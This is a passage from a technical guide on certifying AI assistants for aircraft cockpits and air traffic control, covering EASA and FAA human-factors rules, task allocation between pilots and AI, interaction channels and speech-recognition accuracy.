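The US requirement, 14 CFR 25.1302, has nearly the same text as the European one. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted it in May 2013 to align with EASA. Both versions have paragraphs (a) to (d) and require predictable behaviour and the means to intervene, so an applicant could reuse most of the diversion assistant's matrix.

The EASA and US rules differ most clearly in paragraph (d). EASA assumes the crew acts in good faith. The US text, in eCFR's *§ 25.1302 Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, explicitly lets the applicant exclude errors of manual skill, malicious acts, reckless conduct that shows a substantial disregard for safety, and acts under violence or duress. Over-reliance on AI usually fits none of these categories. A pilot who accepts a recommendation too quickly after seeing a hundred good ones is behaving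 as designers can reasonably expect, so the applicant has to plan for this behavior under both rules.

FAA and EASA guidance has diverged more than their rules have. The FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), the advisory circular that accompanies the rule, is still active in its original version, while EASA replaced its acceptable means of compliance (AMC) in 2023. An applicant who wants approval from both authorities should check that evidence gathered under one document satisfies the other.

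The FAA's 2024 Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance sets out principles but has no counterpart to EASA's numbered human-factors objectives. It separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which continues to change, a distinction that matches EASA's insistence on frozen models. But the FAA also advises against personifying AI and wants people to treat it as a tool, whereas EASA writes of teaming and collaboration. This difference hardly matters for an adviser at Level 1B. For the negotiating assistant, it could affect how each authority sees the application, since EASA would assess a partner with partial authority and the FAA might prefer to assess automation for which the maker and operator are responsible.

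In *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*, Ryan (2026) reported in June that the FAA and EASA had agreed to harmonise approval pathways for advanced technologies and to speed up the integration of automated flight deck systems. Their leaders will review progress regularly. The commitments Ryan describes concern automation in general and do not include a common human-factors standard for AI.

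### Is the existing framework enough?

EASA argues for starting with CS 25.1302 because it wrote the requirement to describe what the crew must be able to do, without specifying the technology. Pilots still need clear information and a way to intervene when a system has learned its behaviour from data. Keeping the requirement also makes use of two decades of experience in applying it, and applicants do not have to wait for a new rule.

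Kirwan is more doubtful because he thinks most existing methods of human-factors assurance were not developed for AI or for teams of people and AI. They grew out of decades of operating experience and accident reports, and AI may develop too fast for the industry to learn that way again. He recalls that the move to electronic "glass" cockpits at first led to a series of accidents in which automation played a part. He also argues that no amount of theoretical training will let pilots follow an AI's calculations unless the system has an added layer of explanation.

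For the HAIKU project, Kirwan drew up 165 requirements in eight areas, ranging from human-centred design to organisational readiness. Three project teams applied them to prototypes, two for the cockpit and one for a control tower. The early results suggest that designers find the requirements acceptable and can use them at different stages of maturity. This is evidence that the list is workable, but nobody has compared the safety of tools that meet it with that of tools that meet CS 25.1302.

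The disagreement is smaller than it first appears. Kirwan places the critical threshold between Levels 2A and 2B, which is also where EASA, in its annex, expects the certification specifications to need changes. EASA also agrees that tools need explanations from Level 1B onwards.

A stronger argument for new methods comes from system safety. In *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation*, Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues examined ARP4761, the standard process for assessing the safety of aircraft systems. It relies on techniques such as fault trees, which trace an accident back to combinations of component failures. These techniques are poorly suited to human performance, in which one person's action depends on what someone else has just done and the situation keeps changing. Lanzi and colleagues acknowledge that this weakness exists without AI, but expect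 it to matter more as systems take over work from people. For example, a diversion could go wrong even though every component of an AI assistant worked, because the captain and the assistant each left fuel monitoring to the other.

Such a design would not comply with CS 25.1302, because the crew would lack information they needed. But an applicant who checked the display, the voice interface and the fuel system separately could miss the problem. The clause already requires evidence for equipment "in combination". For a tool that shares work with the crew, that combination has to include the pilots' tasks as well as the other instruments.

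## Dividing roles and tasks between people and the AI

An applicant has to settle the task allocation pattern, meaning who does what between the pilot and the AI, before designing the screens, because pilots need different information about a task they perform, a task they approve and a task they only watch. If a captain and an AI assistant each leave fuel management to the other, the fault lies in the allocation, and a better display will not help much.

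### Five steps

SafeTeam's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023) describes a method for designers who have no training in human factors. They start with a hierarchical task analysis, which breaks a goal into tasks and each task into smaller steps. They then allocate the functions, and finally assess the risks of the result. SafeTeam refined the method while applying it to two of its own tools. With EASA's concerns about authority and handovers added, the work comes to five steps:

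1. List the tasks, including those that arise only when something fails.
2. For each task, decide who gathers the information, analyses it, decides, acts and checks.
3. Fix who has authority over each decision and who can veto it.
4. Define what triggers a handover in either direction, and how the receiving party confirms it.
5. Play the pattern through in realistic scenarios, looking for workload peaks and for long periods of idle monitoring.

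Boeing's experimental auto-taxi system, a worked case in Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper, shows what the first two steps produce. The system drives an airliner from the runway to the gate. It listens to ground control, reads the clearance back by radio, plans a route and shows it to the crew. Once the pilots confirm the route and activate the system, it operates the thrust, brakes and nosewheel steering. Boeing's list of responsibilities has seven entries, including one for the airline staff who load the airport maps. A designer focused on the cockpit could easily overlook them. The pilots make sure the maps are current, judge whether conditions suit the system, approve the route and can take over at any time. The system works out the aircraft's position, avoids obstacles and follows the route.

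The list also has a weakness, because the pilots and the system both have to look for obstacles. The system detects them, but the pilots remain responsible for safe movement and for overseeing the system, and they cannot oversee obstacle detection without looking for obstacles themselves. Boeing expects a lower workload because one pilot can monitor the system instead of steering. Monitoring may be less work than steering, but it is also easier to do badly, and only a trial with pilots can show which effect is larger.

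In the third step, the applicant needs to record authority separately for each decision, because one exception can affect the AI level. Boeing's pilots can override everything except the readback to ground control, which the system sends without asking them. Strictly speaking, this gives the pilots only partial authority, a feature of Level 2B. The Boeing case still argues for Level 2A, on the grounds that a system belongs to the level it most resembles. That is hard to reconcile with EASA's advice to assume the higher level when in doubt. An applicant could avoid this question by having a pilot approve each readback before it is sent.

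An AI system that works by consent does nothing until a person approves, while one that works by exception goes ahead unless a person objects. HAIKU's assistant for remote control towers, described in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, takes certain actions by exception. The controller watches and steps in if, for example, an aircraft fails to leave the runway. This saves effort, but a controller who doesn't object may agree or may not have looked. Consent is therefore better for steps that can't be reversed.

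Pilots already have a good model for the fourth step. When one pilot passes the controls to the other, both say so aloud, and the first keeps flying until the second has confirmed. A handover between a pilot and an AI needs the same exchange and a rule for what happens if there is no answer. A system that is about to leave its operational design domain also has to hand back control early enough for the pilot to understand the situation.

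For the fifth step, a designer can begin on paper by dividing the time tasks need by the time available. Suppose a pilot has 60 seconds before a turn and needs 20 for a radio call, 25 to configure the aircraft and 30 to check a route the assistant loaded. The ratio is 75/60, or 1.25, so the pilot will do something late or skip it. Without the check, the ratio would be 0.75. The assistant saved the pilot some typing earlier but added reading at the busiest moment. Idle monitoring is harder to spot this way, because a pilot with almost nothing to do for three hours has a low ratio, which looks acceptable.

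### Where the method comes from

Paul Fitts and colleagues published the best-known early guide to dividing tasks between people and machines in a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control. They listed what machines do better, such as responding fast, calculating and repeating a task without variation, and what people do better, such as recognising patterns, improvising and exercising judgement. A designer using "Fitts's list" gives each task to whichever is better at it.

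The preprint of *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* points out that Fitts's list left most of the demanding mental work to people, including interpreting noisy data, and that the boundary between human and machine tasks has since blurred. A model that spots traffic in a camera image, for example, does work that Fitts left to the pilot. Updating the list could correct that, but the list has a deeper flaw, because it treats tasks as if each could be reassigned without affecting the others. Lisanne Bainbridge described the result in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, which is mostly monitoring and rare emergencies. The operator then has to handle the hardest cases while out of practice.

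Skill loss remains a concern. SafeTeam's study of automation for en-route air traffic control lists greater capacity and more support with complex traffic as expected benefits, and skill degradation as a drawback to consider during both development and validation. In a survey of aviation professionals published by EASA (2025), respondents also worried that people would lose knowledge and abilities if AI took over their tasks.

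The second step of the procedure comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, whose four stages also underlie EASA's AI levels. Their model lets a designer automate each stage to a different degree. It includes a ten-point scale for decisions. At point five, called consent, the computer acts if the person approves. At point six, called exception, the person has a limited time to veto the action. The designer judges each candidate combination of automation levels first by its effects on workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill, then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong outcome.

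This is much more useful than a list of strengths, but the stages overlap. An assistant that reduces twelve airports to three has formally only analysed information, yet it has already made most of the captain's decision. A pilot who starts to act also often discovers something that reopens the analysis. The scale measures who has authority but doesn't describe how the parties keep each other informed, which EASA's newer objectives address.

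### Objectives HF-01 to HF-09

HF-01 requires the system to build what EASA calls a situation representation, a picture of the environment, the system and the user's condition from which it can project the near future. The applicant has to ensure that the system receives the right data for long enough, and can process them in time, under every allocation pattern it might work in. For example, an assistant that may take over the radio halfway through a flight must process the radio traffic before then, or its representation will lack what the controller has already said.

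HF-02 concerns the person's own situation awareness. The system can monitor far more parameters than a pilot, so it has to select what matters for the phase of flight, the current task or the pilot's question. HF-03 adds a shared picture. In its guidance, EASA wants this picture to reflect the user's, and wants the system to change its own picture when the user asks. A pilot who knows that a sensor is faulty needs this ability, but a mistaken pilot could use it to overwrite the only independent view on board. One solution would be for the system to follow the pilot's correction while continuing to show that the sensor data disagree.

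HF-04 carries over the two-person rule, under which a second person checks certain decisions or actions. According to EASA, this reduces errors and keeps the second person aware of what the first is doing. The system must request a check where procedures call for one, and must leave the user enough time to absorb the information and intervene.

Three objectives deal with disagreement and bad decisions:

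- HF-05 applies to complex situations in normal operations. Under stress, people can fix on one solution and stop considering others. The system has to work out where the user's plan leads, propose a better one and compare the outcomes in terms such as time, workload or distance flown. If the user rejects the proposal, it must be able to act on that rejection.
- HF-07 applies when time is critical. The system has to detect a poor decision, alert the user and help.
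- HF-08 is the general ability to propose alternatives and argue for them, whether the two parties build a solution together or prepare separate ones and compare them.

HF-07 is the hardest of these to meet. EASA suggests detecting time pressure from the phase of flight, the rate at which the user operates the system and signs of stress in the voice. But a hurried person may still be deciding well. EASA also acknowledges that a decision can only be judged on the information the person had, and that people usually correct an imperfect decision with later ones. A system could therefore interrupt a pilot who is under time pressure and already correcting an earlier decision well. An applicant needs evidence about unnecessary interventions as well as missed ones.

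HF-06 covers complex abnormal situations. The system must identify the problem and its root cause, propose a solution and explain the consequences. It only needs to diagnose problems within its own allocation pattern. In EASA's example, an AI that issues clearances by voice has to work out that no aircraft has heard it because a transmitter has failed. Sometimes the best solution is to switch the AI off. The system then has to tell the user which functions they will lose, since they may not know everything they were relying on it for.

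HF-09 requires the system to change the allocation pattern, or accept a change to it, during operation. In a macro adjustment, a pilot might hand over the radio for the rest of the flight. In a micro adjustment, a pilot who is busy talking on the radio might ask the system to perform a single check. EASA also expects airlines to tailor the allocation to their own operations.

Most of these objectives are meant for Level 2B. In its introductory note, EASA applies the teaming objectives to collaborative systems and expects Level 2A tools to be about as complex as Level 1 tools. HF-04 is the clearest exception, because its guidance says a 2A system must give timely feedback that lets the user double-check or veto its decisions and actions. HF-01 also matters at 2A, because EASA elsewhere wants user trials at both levels to show that the system's picture of the situation matches the user's. HF-09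 does not obviously apply at 2A, where the division of tasks is fixed in advance. The applicability table in Issue 02 lists the levels each objective applies to, and an applicant should copy those entries into the compliance matrix.

The detailed specifications that EASA proposes in NPA 2025-07 would give human-factors provisions more weight than objectives in a concept paper have. EASA did not mention any revision of the teaming objectives when it announced Proposed Issue 03. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, that draft renames the relevant building block "human-centred design" and still treats the human as predominantly responsible at Level 2B. Objective numbers can change between drafts, so applicants should track each objective by its content.

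### Changing the allocation during a flight

HF-09 conflicts with another objective, HF-27, which requires users to know which allocation pattern is in force and exactly which tasks are theirs. Every live change makes that knowledge out of date. The number of patterns also grows quickly with the number of task groups. If four groups of tasks can each belong to either the pilot or the AI, there are 2⁴ = 16 patterns and 16 × 15 = 240 possible switches between them. With seven groups there are 128 patterns, too many for any crew to train for them all.

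One possible solution is for designers to approve a few allocation patterns in advance and allow live changes only between them. EASA does not present this as a solution, but its text provides a basis for it, because EASA places each pattern within a wider allocation scheme and expects roles and tasks to be defined during development. Four patterns would leave 12 possible switches, few enough to teach and test. The system would still change its allocation in real time, as HF-09 requires, but only to patterns that the pilot has seen in training.

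Designers must also decide who, if anyone, starts a switch. If the division of tasks is fixed, nobody does, which makes the system easy to learn. But the pilot then has the same duties in a quiet cruise as in an emergency, and may spend hours watching reliable automation. In 1996, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested whether temporarily returning a task to people would help. Participants in a simulated flight did a tracking task and managed fuel while automation monitored the engines, and they had to notice when the automation failed. They noticed few failures in the first 40 minutes. Some then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes, and they detected significantly more failures after the automation took over again. This supports giving tasks back to people from time to time, even if the system could keep doing them.

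With user-triggered switching, pilots know about every change because they made it, but they have to think about delegating when they are already busy. In 2006, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues compared two systems for switching a tracking task between manual and automatic control. One switched based on participants' brain activity, and the other let participants decide when to switch. Those who controlled the switching reported a higher workload, did worse on a resource-management task and were less aware of instrument settings.

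On workload, this favours AI-triggered switching. But only one task moved between participant and AI in the experiment, so participants had little opportunity to lose track of who was doing what, the danger HF-27 addresses. In a cockpit, a pilot might look up from a checklist to find that the AI has taken over the radio and given back the navigation. Until someone tests that situation, an applicant has a better case for letting the AI propose a switch and the pilot accept it with one word or button. EASA similarly recommends that the system at first only propose changes between speech and displays. The AI would take over a task without consent only if the pilot failed to respond within a time limit, which the applicant would have to justify.

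### An allocation table for the diversion assistant

As an example, the table below applies the second and third steps to the Level 2A version of the diversion assistant, with the captain flying and the first officer on the radio. An airline with different procedures would fill it in differently.

| Task | Gathers and analyses | Decides | Acts | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the weather at the destination | Assistant | Captain | Captain asks for options | First officer, against the official report |
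| Compare airports | Assistant | Captain | Assistant shows the ranking | Conventional fuel and runway calculation |
| Get a new clearance | First officer | Air traffic controller | First officer, by radio | Captain, by listening to the readback |
| Load the route | Assistant | Captain | Assistant | First officer, before it takes effect |
| Set up the approach | Assistant | Captain | Assistant | Both pilots, in the approach briefing |
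| Inform the airline | Assistant | Captain | Assistant, after approval | First officer, by reading the draft |
| Monitor the fuel | Conventional fuel system | Captain | Captain | First officer, at set intervals |

The assistant has no role in the last row, so neither pilot can assume that it is monitoring the fuel. It hands a task back if its weather data are too old, if the flight leaves the conditions the assistant was designed for, or if the controller clears a different route from the one the assistant has loaded.

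The table also shows a workload peak for the first officer, who takes part in five of the seven checks and handles the radio. Most of this work falls in the few minutes after the captain picks an airport. The applicant could schedule the message to the airline for a quieter moment, or let a conventional program compare the loaded route with the clearance.

At Level 2B, the table's entries can change in flight. For example, an engine problem could move the assistant into the "decides" column for the route. A row that can change this way needs a defined trigger, a confirmation step and a way to reverse the change. It also needs a different checker, because the first officer, who would normally check the route, would be busy with the engine.

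### Proxima, EASA's virtual co-pilot

When EASA wrote Issue 02, it knew of no compelling Level 2 application outside research, so the AI task force of its Scientific Committee devised a hypothetical one called Proxima, a virtual co-pilot for large airliners with a single pilot. Proxima is meant to provide teamwork comparable to that of a crew of two or more, and EASA describes it as what Level 2B might look like at its full potential.

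Proxima's tasks follow the traditional division of a pilot's work into flying, navigating, communicating and managing systems. It can configure the aircraft, including lowering the landing gear, enter the route in the flight management system, handle communication, and identify and manage failures. It monitors the pilot's actions and the displays, estimates the pilot's workload and physical state from sensors and cameras, and adjusts its support accordingly.

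In EASA's scenario, the pilot flying from Paris to Frankfurt has descended to about 10,000 feet. During the approach, the automatic flight control system fails and the autopilot disconnects. The pilot decides to fly by hand until landing, which demands constant attention. In today's cockpits, the second pilot would take over the radio, work through the checklist, and set the flaps and gear on request. Proxima has to fill that role. Depending on what it detects, it may interpret information, start a conversation, operate aircraft systems or talk to the controller.

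This example illustrates well why live reallocation is attractive. The pilot has no time to delegate tasks one by one, and a fixed pattern designed for a working autopilot would no longer suit the situation. However, the example would not pass the five steps as a concept of operations.

EASA lists the tasks Proxima can do but does not say which of them it takes over when the autopilot fails, or how the pilot would know. The scenario even has Proxima monitoring "the still functioning AP" (autopilot) just after describing the loss of the autopilot. This is only a slip in an illustration, but in a real application the division of tasks would depend on whether the autopilot was still working.

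Authority is also unclear. EASA classifies Proxima as Level 2B partly because the pilot can oversee and override its decisions. But Proxima must also detect when the pilot is incapacitated and therefore unable to do either. If Proxima then continued the flight, no end user on board could supervise it, which would be much closer to Level 3. Since a system's highest capability determines its level, an applicant would have to either apply for Level 3 or give someone on the ground the authority to take over. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask who remains responsible for a decision in advanced automation, a question that would arise as soon as the only pilot on board was incapacitated.

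The air traffic controller's role has changed too, although EASA calls it "strictly identical" to current operations. If Proxima's communications make the controller doubt that it is working properly, the controller is supposed to tell the pilot. This is a new monitoring task for someone who is responsible for many other aircraft and cannot see Proxima's displays. It belongs in the table and in the workload assessment.

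### Flying with fewer pilots

Proxima assumes that regulators will accept one pilot where they now require two. EASA commissioned a team led by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, to study this question. The study covered two concepts. In extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots are on board but only one is at the controls during cruise while the other rests. In single-pilot operations, one pilot flies the whole trip.

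In results published in June 2025, the team concluded that, with current cockpit designs, extended minimum-crew operations could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls. Its concerns included incapacitation, fatigue, grogginess after waking, the loss of cross-checks and toilet breaks. Several of these show how a task list can be incomplete. For example, a first officer notices if the captain falls asleep, although this task is not on any checklist. An applicant who removes the second pilot has to find someone or something else to do it.

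Manufacturers have been more optimistic about reduced-crew cruise flight. Airbus has worked on it for the A350, and Dassault designed the cockpit of its Falcon 10X business jet with it in mind. The attraction is largely economic, since long flights now carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns resting. The safety argument is that cruise is usually quiet and a modern aircraft can handle many failures by itself until the resting pilot returns. Boeing's position on auto-taxi is more cautious, since it keeps both pilots and gives them final authority over the aircraft's movement.

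Pilots' unions oppose reduced crews. The European Cockpit Association, the US Air Line Pilots Association and the international federation IFALPA have campaigned together to keep at least two pilots on the flight deck. They argue that two pilots catch each other's mistakes and share the work in an emergency, and that airlines want smaller crews to save money. The unions have an interest in protecting pilots' jobs, but the study supports their main safety concerns.

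Air traffic controllers have a similar concern. The policy of IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, is that the controller must retain overall control of the system and remain an active user of automation. An assistant that works by exception, such as HAIKU's, would need more than a veto button to satisfy this policy, because a controller who has a veto can still be passive.

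Professionals' opinions about AI in aviation seem to depend heavily on which tasks it takes over. Respondents to EASA's survey rated their acceptance of eight hypothetical AI scenarios at 4.4 out of 7 on average, but about two-thirds rejected at least one.

### Teammate or tool?

EASA writes that AI-based systems "will soon become teammates". The best argument for calling them teammates is that it directs designers to the right problems. Airlines have spent decades teaching crews to share a plan, cross-check each other and speak up when a colleague is making a mistake. Designers can learn a lot from this training, called crew resource management, about how two parties can fly an aircraft safely, but they have little reason to consult it when designing an ordinary tool. A captain fixed on a bad plan needs something that objects, and people don't expect that of a tool. Kirwan, who wrote the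 HAIKU requirements, adds that assistants able to form goals, negotiate and start tasks by themselves would differ from anything in today's civil cockpits. A designer who treats them as ordinary automation could fail to plan for those interactions.

The first objection to treating an AI as a "teammate" is about responsibility. Unlike a co-pilot, an AI holds no licence, has no legal duties and cannot be asked to account for a decision. Giving it authority can therefore leave the pilot responsible for decisions that the pilot did not make. EASA mentions licensing AI agents, but only as a distant possibility. In *Human-Centered AI* (2022), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman also objects that the metaphor leads designers to imitate people when they could be building powerful tools that people control.

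Kirwan's work also supports this side. He describes current AI systems as "idiot savants" that calculate without understanding, and warns that users of advanced language models can feel as if they are dealing with a person. EASA's preference for the term "situation representation" reflects the same concern, although EASA is inconsistent and refers to the system's "individual situation awareness" in its guidance on HF-03.

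The critics are right about responsibility, and the supporters are right that the interaction needs careful design. A certification project can satisfy both, because an applicant can avoid calling the assistant a teammate and still require it to object to a route with too little fuel, confirm every handover and accept a refusal. The word "teammate" matters more in pilot training. A human colleague notices smoke, an odd vibration or a captain who has gone quiet, even if nobody has listed these as tasks. Pilots who learn to think of the assistant as a colleague may expect the same from it, but it will do only the tasks in the allocation table.

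## Choosing how people and the AI communicate

After dividing the tasks between the pilot and the AI, the applicant chooses the channels the two will use to exchange requests, answers and confirmations. EASA calls these channels interaction modalities. Cockpits and control rooms already use displays, switches and the radio, and AI adds open conversation and gesture. Sixteen objectives in Issue 02, HF-10 to HF-25, cover this choice. Most apply only if the design uses the channel in question, so a cockpit tool without gesture control can skip four of them.

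### A selection procedure

1. For each phase of the operation, note which of the user's channels are free: eyes, ears, hands and voice.
2. List the messages in both directions, with their urgency, their length and whether the user will need to look at them again.
3. Give each message a channel that suits it and is free at that moment.
4. Decide how each side confirms what it has understood, and how the user corrects a mistake.
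5. Choose a fallback for every channel and try it out in noise and under high workload.

EASA does not set out these steps, but its guidance on HF-24 contains the main idea. The system should use voice when the user's hands are busy, and visual or touch signals when the user's ears are. For the diversion assistant, the first and third steps might give this result:

| Situation | Eyes | Ears | Hands | Voice | Suitable channel |
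|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise on autopilot | Mostly free | Free between radio calls | Free | Free between radio calls | Display for the ranking, speech for questions |
| Captain talking to the controller | Free for a glance | Busy | Free | Busy | Silent display |
| Approach flown by hand | Busy | Partly busy | Busy | Free between radio calls | Short spoken messages |

An air traffic controller in heavy traffic may have no free channel. The AI then has to delay its message or show it where the controller is already looking, such as next to the aircraft's label on the radar screen.

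The content of a message matters as much as its timing when choosing between speech and a display. A spoken ranking of three airports with runway lengths and weather is hard to follow, because the listener has to remember the first airport while hearing about the third. "Destination closed" is short enough to speak, and speech reaches a pilot who is looking out of the window. Headings, altitudes and frequencies should appear on a display even if the assistant also speaks them, so that the pilot can check the digits.

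### Comparing the channels

| Channel | What it makes easy | Cognitive cost | Typical failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural speech | Questions that no designer foresaw | Listening, and checking what the system understood | Misunderstanding, or talking over someone | HF-10 to HF-15, HF-21 to HF-23 |
| Fixed-phrase speech | Short commands in a known format | Remembering the phrases and their order | A forgotten phrase | HF-16, HF-22, HF-23 |
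| Gesture | Simple commands without touch or speech | Remembering the gestures | A response to an unintended movement | HF-17 to HF-20 |
| Display and controls | Comparing, rereading and exact entry | Searching the screen, with less time to look outside | An unread message or a wrong entry | Mostly the existing interface rules |
| Combination | Checking one channel against another | Dividing attention | Channels that contradict each other | HF-24, HF-25 |

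Natural speech has the longest list of objectives because a conversation can fail in many ways. Under HF-10, the system has to process what the user says and acknowledge the user's intention. EASA also wants users to be able to spot a wrong interpretation easily. If a pilot says "descend to eight thousand", a display that shows "8,000 ft" makes an error much easier to spot than a spoken "OK".

HF-11 to HF-13 deal with user mistakes. EASA separates misunderstanding, where a listener misses part of the literal message, from misinterpretation, where the listener wrongly fills in something the speaker left out. The system has to detect both from the user's replies and actions, including repeated requests within a short time and later corrections. It can then repeat the message, emphasising the part that went wrong, add context, ask a question or use another sense.

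Misunderstandings are hard to detect because a pilot who disagrees with the assistant behaves much like one who misheard it. If the assistant recommends Lyon and the captain selects Geneva, the captain may prefer Geneva. Repeating the recommendation more emphatically would then be irritating, and HF-05 already requires the system to accept a refusal. A neutral "Geneva selected" works in both cases, since a captain who made a mistake will notice it and one who chose Geneva deliberately can carry on.

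HF-14 requires the system not to interfere with other conversations or activities. The system must take turns, recognise from tone and phrasing when someone has finished, and keep quiet when the user asks, although an urgent message may interrupt background talk. HF-15 requires the system to tell users what it can and cannot do, because a human-sounding voice encourages people to expect too much. For example, if a pilot asks about fuel and the assistant has no access to fuel data, it should say that it lacks access.

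Fixed-phrase speech, which EASA calls spoken procedural language, works like radio phraseology. Each message names a parameter, a value and, if necessary, a qualifier, and has a set form of acknowledgement. This makes messages less ambiguous and errors easier to notice. But users have to remember the syntax and every command, and they are most likely to forget them under stress. HF-16 therefore requires a syntax that is easy to learn and apply. An applicant could keep the list of commands short and borrow phrases that pilots and controllers already use.

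Gestures, which in EASA's definition include eye movements, communicate only from the user to the system. HF-17 requires gestures that people naturally associate with the command, such as pointing a finger up for "climb" and down for "descend". EASA adds that a design should never require a gesture from someone whose hands are occupied, and that users need a way to cancel a gesture. The system also has to ignore unintended gestures (HF-18), recognise the intention behind the others (HF-19) and acknowledge it (HF-20). HF-18 will be difficult to meet in a cockpit, where pilots point at instruments while they talk to each other. Buttons can give most of the same commands and click when pressed, so an applicant needs a good reason to choose gestures instead.

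For many tasks, it is best for the pilot to make requests by voice and the system to reply in text on a display. Speaking leaves the pilot's eyes and hands free, and the written reply shows what the system recognized without adding to the noise.

### Replacing a speech interface that fails

Noise degrades a speech interface, and so does stress, because it changes how people talk. Users mostly notice this when they have to repeat themselves. HF-21 requires that users can turn off natural speech and use other channels instead, and HF-22 requires the system to assess how well the dialogue is going.

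EASA calls a button that mutes the assistant's voice "neither sufficient nor acceptable" in a degraded situation. The pilot still needs the information, and could take the silence to mean that there is nothing to report. If the voice is muted just before a warning that the chosen airport has closed, the warning has to appear somewhere else, in a way that draws attention.

EASA expects the system to provide a way to end the spoken exchange, offer an alternative, confirm that the alternative is working, and allow a return to speech when conditions improve. If the system itself detects that its accuracy is too low, it has to announce that it is suspending speech and indicate which channels it will use instead. For the diversion assistant, the switch might go like this:

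1. The captain corrects the assistant twice in a row, which the applicant has defined as the limit.
2. A message on the display announces that voice input is off and that the touchscreen is active.
3. The assistant cancels any half-finished spoken command and lists it on the display, so that the captain can enter it again or drop it.
4. New messages appear on the display, with a tone for the urgent ones.
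5. When the noise has died down, the assistant offers to turn voice back on, and the captain decides.

EASA does not mention the third step, but without it, a command that the assistant picked up only part of could still take effect after the switch.

The guidance contradicts itself on fixed phrases. The text on HF-21 rules them out as an alternative when noise or an affected voice has degraded natural speech. HF-23 requires the system to be able to switch between natural and fixed-phrase speech, and its guidance recommends switching to fixed phrases when performance drops. An applicant can reconcile the two by choosing the fallback according to the cause of the problem. Fixed phrases help if the system recognizes the words but misinterprets their meaning, but if it cannot recognize the words, the fallback should be a display.

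Another problem with HF-23 is that, read literally, it applies to any speech interface, so even a tool that understands only twelve fixed commands would have to support natural conversation. EASA probably did not intend this, since its guidance describes only the move from natural to fixed-phrase speech, but the applicant should get this confirmed early in the project.

### Adapting the channel automatically

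Automatic adaptation under HF-25 conflicts with the predictability clause of CS 25.1302, because a pilot who expects a spoken warning may miss one shown on the display, or vice versa.

The severity of the conflict depends on what triggers the change. EASA allows the applicant to define the channel in advance for a given task or flight event, and a rule such as "the assistant never speaks while a pilot is using the radio" is both adaptive and predictable. A personal setting that a pilot chooses before the flight also causes no problem. The pilot's momentary state, such as stress or workload, is a more difficult trigger because the system has to estimate it. The system could then behave differently on two landing approaches that look identical to the crew, because it estimated that the captain was calm on one and overloaded on the other.

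EASA's main safeguard is that the system should "initially" propose the shift and let the user override it. (The document labels this guidance HF-24, apparently by mistake.) EASA doesn't explain whether "initially" means at the start of each shift or during the first period in service, after which the system might stop asking. Only the first reading gives the pilot lasting protection. The guidance for HF-24 itself adds a second safeguard, that both the user and the system should be able to select the channel.

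A proposal also takes up attention. Asking an overloaded pilot aloud whether to stop talking would be self-defeating. The proposal could appear on the display instead, and the assistant could hold back routine speech until the pilot answers. An applicant could add some further limits:

- Alerts always keep their usual place and sound.
- An indicator shows which channel is active.
- After a switch, the system waits for a set time before it proposes another, so that it does not flip back and forth.
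- A manual choice by the pilot overrides the estimate of workload for the rest of that phase.

These limits would let pilots learn the system's behaviour in training. Without them, an applicant would have a better case for a first version that offers a few fixed rules and does not estimate the pilot's state.

### How well machines recognise aviation speech

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. General-purpose tools do badly on aviation radio. AIN (2025) reported an 80% word error rate when researchers at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University tried off-the-shelf tools on recordings from 12 busy US airports.

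Training on aviation speech helps speech recognisers a great deal. Park and Yang (2026), in *An Eight-Layer Framework for Synthetic ATC Speech Generation*, adapted OpenAI's Whisper recogniser to tower radio at Daytona Beach, first with 673 real transmissions and then with 288 synthetic ones added. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ATCCaps*, used two collections of real recordings to test a version of Whisper already tuned for air traffic control. Chung (2026), in *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs*, trained a speech language model, which uses its knowledge of language to help interpret unclear audio.

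| Study | Speech | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Park and Yang | Daytona Beach tower, unadapted Whisper | 66.84% |
| Park and Yang | Daytona Beach tower, trained on real speech | 26.09% |
| Park and Yang | Daytona Beach tower, synthetic speech added | 21.88% |
| Li and colleagues | Real radio from a range of airports | 14.85% |
| Li and colleagues | Real Czech-accented radio | 20.02% |
| Chung | Real Czech-accented radio | 16.70% |
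| Chung | Simulated controller speech | 1.18% |

In Chung's results, the error rate on real radio was about fourteen times the rate on simulated speech. *ASTRA* (2026), which describes a training simulator for controllers, cites almost the same gap for another family of models, WhisperATC, with error rates of 1.19% on simulated speech and 16.74% on real recordings. An applicant who tests only in a quiet simulator would therefore learn little about performance in service.

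A single result can also mislead. When Park and Yang repeated their comparison with five random starting points, the benefit of synthetic speech fell from 4.2 percentage points to an average of 0.9, and in two of the five runs synthetic speech made the results worse. They also split their recordings by individual transmission, so parts of the same conversation could appear in both the training and test data, which may make all the adapted models look better than they are.

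The operational design domain should cover noise and accents. In Park and Yang's original experiment, the error rate rose to 28.99% when they left strong interference out of the synthetic training speech. *Utilizing Multimodal Data for Edge Case Robust Call-sign Recognition and Understanding* (2024) found that training on difficult cases, such as clipped audio, also improved callsign recognition in normal conditions. An airline with multinational crews needs test data that includes accents from more than one country. Chung cites a study that trained Whisper on about 11 hours of Southeast Asian-accented radio and reached a 9.82% error rate, better than models trained on Western accents.

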